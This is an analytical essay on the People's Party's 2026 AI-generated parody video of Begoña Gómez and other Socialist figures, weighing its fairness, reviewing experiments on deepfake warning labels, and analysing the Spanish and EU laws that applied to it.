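Sémper has a good argument. Six people awaiting trial would not confess one after another, with the same punchline, on the social media accounts of the party that wants them convicted. Íñigo Navarro, a former dean of law at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, made much the same point from outside the party. "Given the context", he said, everyone knows that those people did not say those things. That is probably right for someone who had seen Sánchez's original video and then watched the whole parody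 on the PP's account.

Both men said "everyone", though, which is a much stronger claim than "most people". If one in a hundred of the video's nearly two million plays misled somebody, that would be about 20,000 plays. A viewer who gets only ten seconds of the video from a relative also loses the context, because the clip comes without the slogan before it or the closing card after it.

López's warning concerned such viewers. He was a member of the government under attack, and he offered no evidence that anybody had been fooled. The general worry had some basis. According to a headline that ran beside Crónica Central's *El PSOE anuncia posibles acciones legales contra el PP por un vídeo* (2026), fact-checkers had confirmed that a picture of half-naked elderly people in Paris, shared by Vox's leader Santiago Abascal, was made with AI. If fact-checkers had to settle the picture's origin, it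 was not obvious to everyone. But that was a still image of strangers, so it is weak evidence that a labelled parody of famous people would fool viewers.

Antena 3's *La IA entra en campaña electoral* (2026) reports that the morning programme *Espejo Público* asked its panel on October 23 whether AI could impersonate very well-known people and fool viewers. In general it plainly can, but whether this video did so depends on which mistake counts as being fooled. Sémper denied only that people would believe the footage was real. His defence does not cover a viewer who noticed the label but took the words for real testimony.

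Sémper was also talking about intent, while López was talking about effect. Both could be right, because the PP may have meant everyone to get the joke and some viewers may still have missed it. Neither politician had evidence about what viewers believed, which experiments could test.

José Javier Olivas, who studies populism and AI biases at Spain's National University for Distance Education, was more critical. He called the video a "red line" in how campaigns normally unfold and said that using other people's images and "putting words in their mouths that they're not saying" qualifies as disinformation. That definition is too broad. From 1995 to 2008, the Spanish television programme *Las noticias del guiñol* put invented words into the mouths of latex puppets of politicians, and few people would call that disinformation. A puppet needs no label because viewers can see that it isn't the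 politician. Olivas's objection therefore holds only if realistic copies leave viewers with doubts that puppets do not, which returns to López's point.

### Were the lines fair comment?

Fair comment usually means an opinion, however harsh or exaggerated, that rests on facts the audience can check. The law has its own tests for satire, but the PP was also arguing that Sánchez had invited voters to be proud of the left while courts were investigating people close to him. That is an ordinary political argument, and an opposition party is entitled to make it, even rudely.

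The video's lines are not equally well founded. The one about kickbacks refers to accusations that had been in the courts for more than a year. The fake Zapatero confesses to hiding jewellery in a safe, while the real Zapatero denied any wrongdoing and the judge was still gathering evidence. On October 27, according to a headline beside Cruz Martín's report, the state property office sent the judge a list of gifts to Zapatero that did not include some jewels from Arabia. That omission may turn out badly for him.

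Montse Mínguez's line seems to have been about property. Antena 3's headline mentions her partner's flats alongside Gómez's university chair, which would explain why the PP included her. Owning flats is not an offence, and her partner's flats are a weak reason to group her with people accused of taking bribes.

Satire usually exaggerates. A cartoonist might have drawn Gómez on a throne in a lecture hall. Her line in the video hardly exaggerates. It repeats what her accusers say, and the only invention is that she agrees with them. If Sémper says that Gómez owes her chair to her husband, listeners can discount the claim because he is her husband's opponent. They lose that reason for doubt when the claim appears to come from Gómez herself, and people rarely make false admissions that damage them.

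The PP's best answer is that this effect requires someone to believe the admission. If everyone can tell that the PP wrote the words, the confession is only the party's accusation in another form, and it is as fair or unfair as it would be if Sémper made it himself. The satire defence therefore depends more than the party acknowledged on whether the video deceives viewers.

Even journalists who knew the video was fake could summarise it in ways that made its accusations sound stronger. Salvador (2026), in *"Então sim, sou esquerdalha". Vídeo de Inteligência Artificial do PP gera polémica*, an article for the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, describes Socialist figures admitting "their alleged crimes", although some of the lines in the video describe no crime.

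The PP could cite El País, a newspaper usually closer to the Socialists, which consulted nine legal experts. A majority thought the video was not illegal because of its AI label and overall tone of political satire. Juan Antonio Lascuraín, a professor of criminal law at the Autonomous University of Madrid quoted by the Guardian, said that whether the video was "appropriate, exemplary or ethically and politically correct" was quite another matter. The majority's opinion supports the PP's right to publish such a video, but it does not show that the video treated its six subjects fairly.

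The PP's question about Leire Díez suggested that the Socialists were more upset about a fake Díez than about what the real one had allegedly done. The jibe about their priorities has some force, but it has no bearing on whether the fabricated lines were fair to Gómez, who had no part in Díez's recordings.

### Is a prime minister's wife a fair target?

Gómez was not a candidate and held no public office, but the PP had argued for years that her conduct was still open to criticism. In June 2024, Sémper said that prime ministers' spouses should behave scrupulously and transparently, and that Gómez's case was ethically unacceptable whatever the courts decided (PP, *Sémper exige explicaciones a Sánchez*, 2024). According to El Cronista, Feijóo said that summer that when investigators look into corruption around a prime minister, "the problem is the prime minister's". In April 2026 he went further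 and told PP members of Congress that Sánchez should not remain in office while his wife faced prosecution.

These are sound reasons for discussing Gómez's case, since nobody can debate the influence-peddling accusation without mentioning her marriage, but they are much weaker reasons for making a deepfake of her. Feijóo holds Sánchez responsible, and Sánchez is the one person the PP could have deepfaked without raising this objection. He does not appear in the video, although it parodies one of his own videos.

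Sánchez's phrase about harassers makes most sense as an answer to this question. It concerns what someone does to a person by using her face and voice without consent, and the complaint would stand even if every viewer in Spain recognised the fake. So Sémper's reply that everyone could see the joke doesn't answer the complaint. A person being mocked is not much helped by the audience knowing that it is watching an impression. But "harassment" normally suggests repeated acts against an individual, and one video with six people in it is a doubtful example. The PP's earlier parody, which showed Gómez in a swimsuit, strengthens Sánchez's case a little.

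Gómez's status as a defendant seems a better objection to the video than her marriage. Also in the summer of 2024, after she had declined to testify before Judge Peinado, Feijóo said that he could not see why she would stay silent if she had nothing to hide, unless she wanted to discredit the judge. She was using a right that every suspect in Spain has. The video invented a statement for her after she had chosen not to make one. It appeared before a jury trial, so some of her eventual jurors may have heard the deepfake say that she has her chair thanks to her husband. In the same April speech, El Cronista reported, Feijóo said that people should respect the courts and not show contempt for them, a position that is hard to reconcile with a fabricated confession by someone awaiting trial.

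Sánchez had also brought his wife into the campaign. He announced her complaint in an election interview, where he also said he had consulted her before calling the election, and he raised the deepfakes again in November. The PP could fairly say that he was using her for sympathy. His statements make her role in the campaign open to comment, but they do not mean that she consented to being copied in a deepfake.

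During that 2024 television appearance, Sémper suggested swapping the people involved and imagining what would happen. The same exercise applies to the video. If the Socialists had published a deepfake of Feijóo's partner confessing to favours from his government in Galicia, with a faint line of text at the bottom, the PP probably would not have praised its originality.

### Does an official party account carry a higher duty?

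López's remark about official accounts is a separate argument from his warning about inexperienced viewers, and in some ways a better one, because it doesn't require proof that anyone was fooled. A party seeking votes benefits from the accusation whether viewers get the joke or take it literally, while a comedian gains nothing when an audience is misled by an impression. The party also uses the same account to announce policies and candidates, and it wants people to believe those announcements.

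One serious reply is that an official account is the most honest place for such a video, if a party makes one at all, because everyone can see who is responsible. The PP seems to have relied on the satire defence instead. In the Buenos Aires case of 2025, supporters posted the fake Macri video from their own accounts, so the party could distance itself from it. With the PP's video, journalists knew whom to question, and Gómez and Díez knew whom to accuse.

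The PP's account also had a reputation for mockery. Alongside its report on Gómez's complaint, El Español advertised a profile of the party's community manager, who described his spitefulness as a combination of Risto, a caustic television judge, and Topuria, a champion fighter. Regular followers would have expected a joke, but the video reached far more people than that. Even regular followers could not rely on the account to label AI images, since it had posted some of Sánchez without a label only days earlier.

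The Socialists were poorly placed to demand high standards because their own communications director had shared an unlabelled AI picture of demonstrators in 2023. The picture showed a crowd rather than a named person confessing, but if parties owe voters more care than comedians do, the Socialists owed it then too. The inconsistency counts against the party's sincerity more than against López's argument.

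The extra duty is harder to define. A ban on parody by parties would have covered the PP's island video and Sumar's banana cartoon, which did little harm. El Plural's *El PP lleva los ‘deepfakes’ a la campaña y abre una batalla* (2026) described the dispute as a battle over the limits of political propaganda. The narrowest limit that would address the critics' objections is one on realistic copies of real people saying things they never said. A party could still accuse Gómez of owing her chair to her husband, but it would have to make the accusation itself instead of using a realistic copy of her.

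## What experiments show about fake confessions and warning labels

About nine months before the People's Party posted its video, two psychologists at the University of Bristol published experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and were warned that it was fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that around half of the people who accepted that the confession was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. This suggests that a label is not enough, although the people in these videos were invented and the warnings were much clearer than the party's.

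### The Bristol experiments

In the first two experiments, in November 2022 and April 2023, American participants read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched a one-minute video in which a hidden camera in a bar seemed to catch him admitting that he took a bribe. An actor had played the scene, and software had replaced his face with another actor's. A control group watched the original scene with the noise of a slot machine over the incriminating words. Everyone then answered the question "Do you think John Carter is guilty of a crime?" on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answer in their own words.

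The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both warnings included a short explanation of what a deepfake is. The third experiment, in September 2024, used British participants and a milder confession, an AI-generated video in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, admits that someone saw her eating meat.

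The table gives the percentage in each group who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Confession drowned out | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned viewers who accepted it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 12.0 | – | – | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 2 (bribe) | 10.4 | 86.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 44.7 |
| 3 (eating meat) | – | 87.5 | – | 56.0 | 50.0 |

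The specific warning clearly helped. In the second experiment, it cut the share of viewers who relied on the video from 86.5 to 47.1 percent and lowered the average guilt rating from 2.14, a little above "probably yes", to 0.62, below "maybe yes". Many of those who still relied on the video were therefore leaning towards guilt without being sure of it. But viewers with no other evidence should have answered "impossible to say", and the warned group's average rating stayed measurably above that. In the first experiment, warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

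The general warning lowered the guilt ratings about as much as the specific one, but it did not make people more likely to think this video was fake. It also lowered the ratings among people who watched a genuine recording of the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which seem to work by making people distrust all video.

Most participants who recognised the deepfake cited something in the video, such as a visual flaw, as the reason. Fewer than half mentioned the warning. If people rely more on what they see than on a warning, warnings may be less effective against deepfakes without visible flaws.

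The main weakness of the experiments is that Carter is fictional. A participant who knows that the video is fake may still answer the question about guilt as if Carter were a character in a story, where the confession is the only clue. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. The problem especially affects their most striking result, because "he is guilty even though the video is fake" makes more sense about a character than about a real official.

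A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. It is not an independent check, because Clark and Lewandowsky are among the co-authors. It reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. The warning described the video as "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false". It reduced belief in the politician's guilt but left it well above the level among people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and the convictions together reduced the video's effect by only about half.

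### Deepfakes of politicians people already know

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) reports an experiment from spring 2023 in which 802 Austrians saw a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real interview clip, and another saw a deepfake in which she says that Christian refugees from Ukraine are particularly welcome. The deepfake group found its clip much less credible than the other group found the real one (2.37 against 3.78 on a seven-point scale). Yet the deepfake group agreed more strongly that she favours Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47) and rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06).

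These effects are about half a point out of seven, and the deepfake did not change agreement with three other false statements about the EU. A cruder video, made by cutting in sound from her other interviews, created at least as much false belief about her. Still, the experiment shows that people can doubt a video and think worse of the person in it anyway. Borja Sémper, the PP's spokesman, did not distinguish between believing a video and being influenced by it.

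*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Michael Hameleers and three colleagues found the same pattern among more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In 2021 they made deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters and of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacking immigrants. Most participants saw that something was wrong, but their opinion of the politician still dropped. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and advice on spotting false news had almost no effect.

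The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, and the videos did not change anyone's policy views. If the PP's video worked the same way, little of its direct effect would have lasted the 39 days until the vote. But the American participants who saw the deepfake twice thought even worse of Pelosi, and newspapers and politicians kept the PP's video in circulation for weeks.

The fake Pelosi and Buma also said things that nobody would expect of them, which helped viewers spot the deepfakes. The fake Begoña Gómez says what her accusers had been saying for two years. *Responses to Political Deepfakes With Varying Degrees of Deception* (2025) tested both plausible and implausible deepfakes on 601 people. Those who distrusted a plausible one mostly attributed their distrust to the politician's insincerity. Some may have sensed that something was wrong and blamed the politician for it.

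Fact-checks worked better in another experiment. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake evidence of a scandal involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made participants less willing to say they would vote for him, while text alone did neither. A journalist's fact-check reduced the harm. The politician was fictional, so participants had no earlier opinions of him that the video could revive, which may be why the correction worked better than it did for Pelosi.

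Dan's result for text also conflicts with older research. In autumn 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested deepfakes of public officials on more than 5,700 Americans. The summary *Deepfakes Fool Voters* reports that the videos fooled people, but no more than headlines or audio did. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a similar result for amateur deepfakes, which may be no more effective than plain text. These findings don't establish that a written accusation from the PP would have done as much damage as its video, because they compare a fake video with a false report of the same event. The PP would have made the accusation under its own name, and voters would have discounted it as coming from a rival.

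### Recognising AI video and noticing a label

Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, had warned that people unused to AI could easily confuse the PP's video with reality. Recent tests show that viewers often struggle to tell the difference from the picture alone. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people without professional experience of AI or video to judge 36 short clips, half of them real. Participants were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were right only 43 percent of the time about clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description, which they took for real more often than not.

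Clips that began as a still picture were much easier to spot, and participants identified them 79 percent of the time. The makers of the PP's video may have worked that way, but the researchers used a different model for each technique, so the gap may come from the models. Participants mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI. All the clips were silent, so participants had no voices to judge.

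Other tests give very different figures. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports that people who saw a synthetic video of a person beside real footage marked it as a possible fake only 40.2 percent of the time. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 participants were right in 75.3 percent of cases, partly because some of the videos had an obviously artificial style. The rate at which people recognise AI video depends heavily on which videos the researchers choose.

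These tests don't contradict Sémper, because their clips lacked the context he was relying on. But they suggest that a viewer who missed that context might not recognize the PP's video as fake. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used clips from recent generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, found that people who overestimate their ability to spot AI video are more willing to share it.

A label can alert people to fakes they would otherwise miss, if they notice it. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, tested ten designs on 911 people and found that labels made them more likely to believe that AI had made the content. Even a label in the corner can register. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers recorded people's brain activity as they looked at faces with a label at the bottom right, and an early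 response was stronger whenever a label was present. But participants looked at one still face in a laboratory, so the result may not hold for a vertical video in a moving feed.

No known published experiment has tested a label as small and faint as the PP's on a political deepfake. Spearing and her co-authors showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds, and they note that real labels, which are often subtle, may work less well. The PP's label had the advantage of staying on screen through all the confessions, but its wording was weaker. The Bristol warnings explained that a deepfake shows people saying things they did not say, while the PP's label said only that AI had generated the content.

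Some studies found that labels had no effect on persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. Most believed the label, but the arguments were just as persuasive with it as without it. The Royal Society paper *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* also reports that a disclaimer failed to reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. These results carry over poorly to the PP's video because a confession, unlike a policy argument, is worth nothing unless the person really made it.

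A label can also hurt the party that uses it. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that AI disclaimers made viewers more distrustful of campaign advertisements, even those made without AI. That gives a party a reason to keep its label small. A clear label on the PP's video might also have turned some viewers against the PP, whether or not it helped Gómez.

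### How far the findings apply to the PP's video

The experiments with fictional people apply better to some of the six than to others. Most Spaniards had heard of Gómez and José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero for years, so a few seconds of fake video had to compete with a great deal of earlier news. Montse Mínguez was much less familiar, and the fake confession might be the first thing some viewers learned about her, as it was with John Carter.

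Party loyalty also affected the results, but not always in the same way. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports that Americans in the 2020 experiments were readier to dismiss a scandal that hurt their own side. In the 2021 experiments, however, the politicians' own supporters changed their opinion most, because opponents already thought so badly of them. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports that people who disapproved of Joe Biden were better at remembering which statements had come from labelled deepfakes of him.

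PP voters may not have been the most affected, since they had the least room to think worse of Gómez and Socialist voters had the most. But Socialist voters could see that the PP had posted the video, which gave them an obvious reason to reject it. The Bristol participants had no such clue, because their warning seemed to come from the social media platform and contained no information about who had made the deepfake or why.

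The video was also a parody, which favours the PP because a viewer who gets the joke has a second warning that the video is fake. Lu and Yuan (2024, *I know it's a deepfake*) showed deepfake parodies of politicians talking about climate change to 2,808 Americans across two experiments. An AI disclaimer before the video helped participants recognise the parody. To recognise the PP's parody, viewers also needed to know Sánchez's original video. Vázquez Gago's article gave readers that context by printing a still from it beside the deepfake of Gómez.

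Recognising satire does not make it harmless, however. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes an experiment in which 1,346 people watched videos of Donald Trump, including a satirical deepfake in which he takes back false statements about wind energy. Funny deepfakes like this could reduce people's false beliefs. If they can correct false beliefs, they can presumably also create them. Vaccari and Chadwick used a satirical deepfake in 2020, but Clark and Lewandowsky doubt that reactions to satire show how people would react to serious deepfakes. For the same reason, Clark and Lewandowsky's own results on serious deepfakes may not apply to the PP's parody.

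The Bristol percentages cannot be applied to the nearly two million plays of the People's Party's video to estimate how many people it influenced. In the second experiment, 16 of the 34 people who got the specific warning (47.1 percent) relied on the fake confession, but with so few people, chance alone could easily move that figure by 17 points in either direction. In the control group, 10.4 percent also blamed Carter on the strength of the experiment's video, without hearing the confession, so the confession itself accounts for only about 37 points. The researchers also paid people to watch the whole video and excluded anyone who could not answer a question about its last few seconds, whereas the two million plays include partial and repeat viewings.

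The arithmetic also holds only if every viewer was undecided. If the two million plays came from a million people, half of them heard a confession, and 60 percent of those had already made up their minds about Gómez, then 200,000 undecided people heard it, and 37 percent of them is about 74,000. All three assumptions are guesses, and other reasonable guesses would give anything from a few thousand people to several hundred thousand.

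Only a study of Spanish viewers could narrow that range. No known published survey has asked them whether they noticed the label, thought the words were real, or changed their minds about anyone in the video.

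## The laws that applied to the video

The laws that applied to the People's Party's video mostly concern whether it was an advertisement, whether a realistic copy counts as a caricature, or whether the party accused somebody of a crime. Few depend on how many viewers it misled. On October 22, 2026, the day after the video appeared, Spain had no statute written for political deepfakes. Begoña Gómez and the other five had to rely on a Penal Code from 1995 and a law on honour and image from 1982. An electoral law from 1985 and a group of EU regulations also applied, one of which had begun requiring labels on deepfakes less than three months earlier.

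### Denuncia and querella

A denuncia is a report of a possible offence. Anyone can make one to the police, a prosecutor or a judge, without a lawyer, and doing so does not make them a party to the case. A querella is a formal written complaint, signed by a lawyer, in which the complainant asks to take part in the prosecution. A judge can refuse to open proceedings on either if the facts described, even if true, would not be an offence.

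Gómez filed a denuncia, as Sánchez confirmed in the interview that Cruz Martín reported. Under article 215 of the Penal Code (BOE, *Código Penal*, 1995), a court can punish calumny or insult only if the offended person files a querella, unless the attack was on a public official over their official duties. Gómez held no office, so the exception did not apply. A private person must also try to settle the matter at a conciliation hearing first. Her denuncia could start a case about the misuse of her image, but it could not by itself lead to a conviction for calumny or insult.

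### Calumny and insult

Article 205 defines calumny as accusing someone of a crime while knowing that the accusation is false or with "reckless disregard for the truth". The penalty is six months to two years in prison or a fine of 12 to 24 months if the accuser spreads the accusation through the press, broadcasting or a similarly effective medium, and a post with nearly two million plays surely counts as one. Spanish courts calculate such fines by the day, at between 2 and 400 euros depending on the offender's means, so a 24-month fine can cost from 1,440 to 288,000 euros.

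The fabricated line about kickbacks comes closest to this offence, because taking kickbacks is a crime. But proving that the crime happened is a complete defence under article 207. Even without that proof, the complainant must show that the PP knew the accusation was false or did not care whether it was true. The party knew that the man in the video had never spoken the words, but article 205 concerns what it knew about the crime, and the PP could cite years of police reports and court orders as grounds for believing the crime had happened. The Code has no specific offence of inventing a confession to a crime that the inventor sincerely believes took place.

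Calumny is a poor fit for Gómez's case because the line about the chair spoken by the deepfake of Gómez, as EITB reports it, does not describe a crime. The lines about prostitutes and about the flats of Montse Mínguez's partner do not describe crimes either.

Insult, under article 208, doesn't require an accusation of a crime. It covers any act or expression that injures someone's dignity by damaging their reputation or self-esteem, if the public would consider it serious. A factual allegation counts as serious only if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Gómez has a better argument here. Taken literally, the video shows her admitting something, and the PP knew she had admitted nothing. The party would answer that nobody should take a parody literally, and that it alleged only what her accusers had been alleging in court since 2024.

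A conviction for insult would bring only a fine, of 6 to 14 months if the insult was made in public. Before convicting, the judge would have to consider whether the speaker was exercising freedom of expression, which carries particular weight when a party criticises a government just before an election.

### Using a person's image to humiliate them

The offence that best suits a denuncia (criminal complaint) is in article 172 ter.5, which Parliament added to the Penal Code in 2022. It punishes anyone who uses a person's image without consent to make adverts or open false profiles on social networks, contact pages or any other public medium, if this causes the person to be harassed, hounded or humiliated. The penalty is three months to a year in prison or a fine of 6 to 12 months. The obvious example is a fake advert for sexual services that uses a real woman's photograph.

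The PP did not have Gómez's consent, and a copy realistic enough for everyone to recognise is arguably her image even though no camera recorded it. But the party used its own account, so there was no false profile, and the case depends on whether the video counts as an "advert" (*anuncio*). In everyday Spanish, a party's campaign spot can be an *anuncio*. A criminal court, however, cannot extend an offence to conduct that merely resembles what the law describes, and a free post on a party's account is fairly different from a fake listing on a contact page.

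The basic stalking offence, in the first paragraph of the same article, requires insistent and repeated conduct that disrupts the victim's daily life. The fifth paragraph does not, so a single video could be enough if it humiliated Gómez. The judge who rejected her complaint on December 3 found neither hounding nor humiliation, according to Público's *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP* (2026).

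Article 173.1 has a stricter test. It carries six months to two years in prison for degrading treatment that seriously undermines a person's moral integrity. *The right to intimate image and the Penal Code*, a legal study of sexual deepfakes, describes how hard it is to apply the article even to those, and considers serious insult and article 172 ter.5 as alternatives. The People's Party's video is a much weaker case, because it shows a fully clothed figure talking about a university chair.

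EITB said Gómez's complaint was about the impersonation of her image, but Spanish law has no general offence of that name. The nearest is usurpation of civil status under article 401, which requires someone to take over another person's identity and act as that person. The PP published the video under its own name and never pretended that Gómez ran the account.

Of the offences discussed here, a court can convict an organisation only of the one against moral integrity. For the others, a judge would have to identify the individuals responsible, and the PP has not publicly named the people who wrote the lines or generated the pictures.

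### Honour, image and caricature in civil law

A civil claim avoids several of these obstacles. Under Organic Law 1/1982 (BOE's *Ley Orgánica 1/1982* (1982)), a claimant does not have to prove a crime or a financial loss. Once a court finds an unlawful intrusion into someone's honour, privacy or image, it must presume harm. The claimant can sue the People's Party itself, so it matters less who operated the software.

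Article 7 lists the intrusions, and three of them could fit the video:

- publishing a person's image without consent (7.5)
- using someone's name, voice or image for advertising, commercial or similar purposes (7.6)
- attributing facts to someone, or passing judgement on them, in a way that injures their dignity or reputation (7.7)

The second again depends on whether a party's video is advertising. The third concerns honour and is probably the most useful to the six people in the video, since their main grievance is what the video shows them confessing to.

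The PP's best defence is the exception for caricature in article 8.2. The right to one's own image does not prevent caricatures of people who hold public office or have a profession with a public profile, as long as the caricature accords with "social custom". José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero and José Luis Ábalos no longer hold government posts, but they come within the purpose of the exception because they once did. The exception applies less clearly to Gómez, who never held public office and whose profession did not make her famous. A court could still treat her as a public figure because of the investigation and the years of publicity about it, but it would have to interpret the exception's wording broadly.

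It is also unclear whether a realistic copy counts as a caricature. A caricature distorts its subject, and viewers can tell from the distortion that they are looking at a drawing or an impression. The PP's copies exaggerate what people say but leave their faces and voices unchanged. Even if a court accepted the copies as caricatures, the exception would not block a claim under article 7.7, because it limits the right to one's image and does not mention honour.

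The outcome then depends on Article 20 of the Constitution, which protects freedom of expression but limits it by the rights to honour and to one's own image. The Constitutional Court has never treated humour as a complete excuse. In judgment 176/1995, about a comic book that mocked the victims of Nazi concentration camps, it held that the Constitution protects no right to insult. In judgment 23/2010, on satirical photomontage, it recognised that manipulated pictures of public figures can help to form public opinion, but gave much less protection to mockery that serves only to ridicule somebody.

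The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law Spanish courts follow, gives satire more protection. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), it defended the exhibition of a painting that put newspaper photographs of real people's faces, including a politician's, on naked painted bodies in sexual poses. The painting was far cruder than anything in the PP's video, but the court ruled this way partly because the painting did not even suggest reality. A lawyer for Gómez would cite that reasoning, though almost all the rest of the judgment would help the PP.

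These precedents favour the party over the former ministers. The video is about government corruption, appeared a few weeks before an election, and parodies a message the prime minister had just published. Most of the legal experts El País consulted also thought it was lawful. Gómez and Mínguez have a better chance than the former ministers, Gómez because she held no office and Mínguez because her link to the corruption cases is so weak, but neither would be certain to win.

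If one of them won, the court could order the party to delete the video, pay damages and hand over any profit from it. The court would consider the size of the audience when setting damages for moral harm. It could also order the PP to publish the judgment at its own expense, with at least as much reach as the video had. The right to sue lasts four years, so all six have until October 2030. A criminal judge's refusal to open a case does not decide a civil claim.

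### Electoral law before and during the campaign

Spain's electoral law regulates when and where parties may advertise, but regulates what they may show much less. Article 53, which was in force when the video appeared, bans parties from advertising on posters, in commercial space or in the media before the campaign, even if they present it as part of their ordinary activities.

An insertion normally means space that somebody else sells or provides, and a post on the PP's own X account does not fit that meaning. A broader reading of the article would ban parties from posting anything persuasive for over a month. The complaint would have been much stronger if the PP had paid a platform to promote the video. The Central Electoral Board, which rejected the Socialists' complaint, can fine a private offender between 100 and 1,000 euros for breaking rules of this kind. That is a trivial sum for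 a national party, so an order to remove a post would matter more.

Once the campaign begins, parties may advertise openly, within limits on spending and ad placement. Article 58 bis, added in 2018, covers propaganda that parties send by electronic messaging or buy on social networks. They must identify it clearly as electoral, but they do not have to disclose that software generated the people in it.

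Under Article 148, when someone commits calumny during an election campaign and in connection with it, the court must choose a prison sentence from the upper part of the normal range. The rule probably does not apply to the PP's video, because the party published it 23 days before the campaign began, but a complainant could argue that the offence continued while the post stayed online.

None of these provisions mentions AI. Congress took up an amendment to the electoral law on June 18, 2026, in a fast-track procedure with a single reading (Congreso de los Diputados, *Acta taquigráfica de la sesión plenaria*, 2026). Press reports on the dispute over the video do not mention any resulting rule on deepfakes.

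### The European duty to label deepfakes

Article 50.4 of the EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Economist & Jurist, a Spanish legal magazine, noted that a further group of the Act's obligations, including this one, would begin to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in late July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave the makers of existing AI generators more time to add machine-readable marks to their output. It did not change the date for people who publish deepfakes, so the disclosure duty applied to the PP.

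Under the Act, a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. If Borja Sémper, the PP's spokesman, was right that everyone could see the joke, the video was arguably not a deepfake in the legal sense and needed no label, although the party labelled it anyway. An authority would probably reject this argument, because the definition refers to "a person" and some people would mistake a realistic copy of Gómez for her.

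The duty falls on the "deployer", which is whoever uses the AI system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. If the party's own AI team made the video, the deployer was the PP. If an outside agency made it, it would be less clear who the deployer was, though the PP could hardly deny involvement if it ordered and published the video.

A deployer must normally disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content. If a work is "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional, the deployer must still disclose that it contains such content, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

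Article 50.5, which applies to satire too, requires the information to be "clear and distinguishable" and to reach viewers no later than their first exposure to the content.

The PP's label easily meets some of these rules. "Content generated with AI" is more or less what article 50.4 requires, because the Act does not oblige anyone to add that the people shown never said the words. The label was also on screen during the confessions, early enough to meet a rule about first exposure.

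The label probably complied in its wording and timing but fell short, or nearly did, in its visibility, because the lettering was tiny and semi-transparent. The lighter rule lets a satirist choose an unobtrusive label, but viewers must still be able to read it. The PP could easily have used opaque letters twice the size without harming the joke. No authority is known to have ruled on whether the label complied.

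It is doubtful that any Spanish authority could have fined the party. The Act caps fines at 15 million euros, or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher, but leaves each country to name its supervisors and write its penalty rules. Spain's supervisors and penalty rules were in a bill, Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), whose preamble describes a penalty regime as indispensable for making the Act's obligations effective.

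The bill would have put the data protection agency in charge of supervising AI systems for border control and biometrics, the judges' governing council in charge of those for the courts, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, in charge of the rest. An early draft from March 2025 had assigned AI in democratic processes to the Central Electoral Board. The later version left the Board out, so in October AESIA would have had to decide whether to fine the main opposition party during an election. AESIA belongs to the ministry of Óscar López, a Socialist who had just condemned the video.

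### Political advertising, platforms and personal data

Since October 2025, an EU regulation on political advertising has required a label showing who paid for an advertisement and which election it concerns. Its definition of political advertising includes material that a party produces itself. But most of the duties fall on businesses that sell advertising services, which a platform does not do when it carries a party's post for free. Meta, which owns Instagram, stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect, and TikTok had already banned them. The regulation would have mattered mainly if the PP had paid to spread the video on X, and there is no sign that it did.

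Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can notify X, Instagram or TikTok of content they consider illegal, and a platform that knowingly leaves illegal content up can lose its protection from liability. But the Act does not define what is illegal. A platform that received a notice from Gómez would have had to judge for itself whether the video was lawful caricature or a violation of her honour under Spanish law, a question on which experts in that law disagreed.

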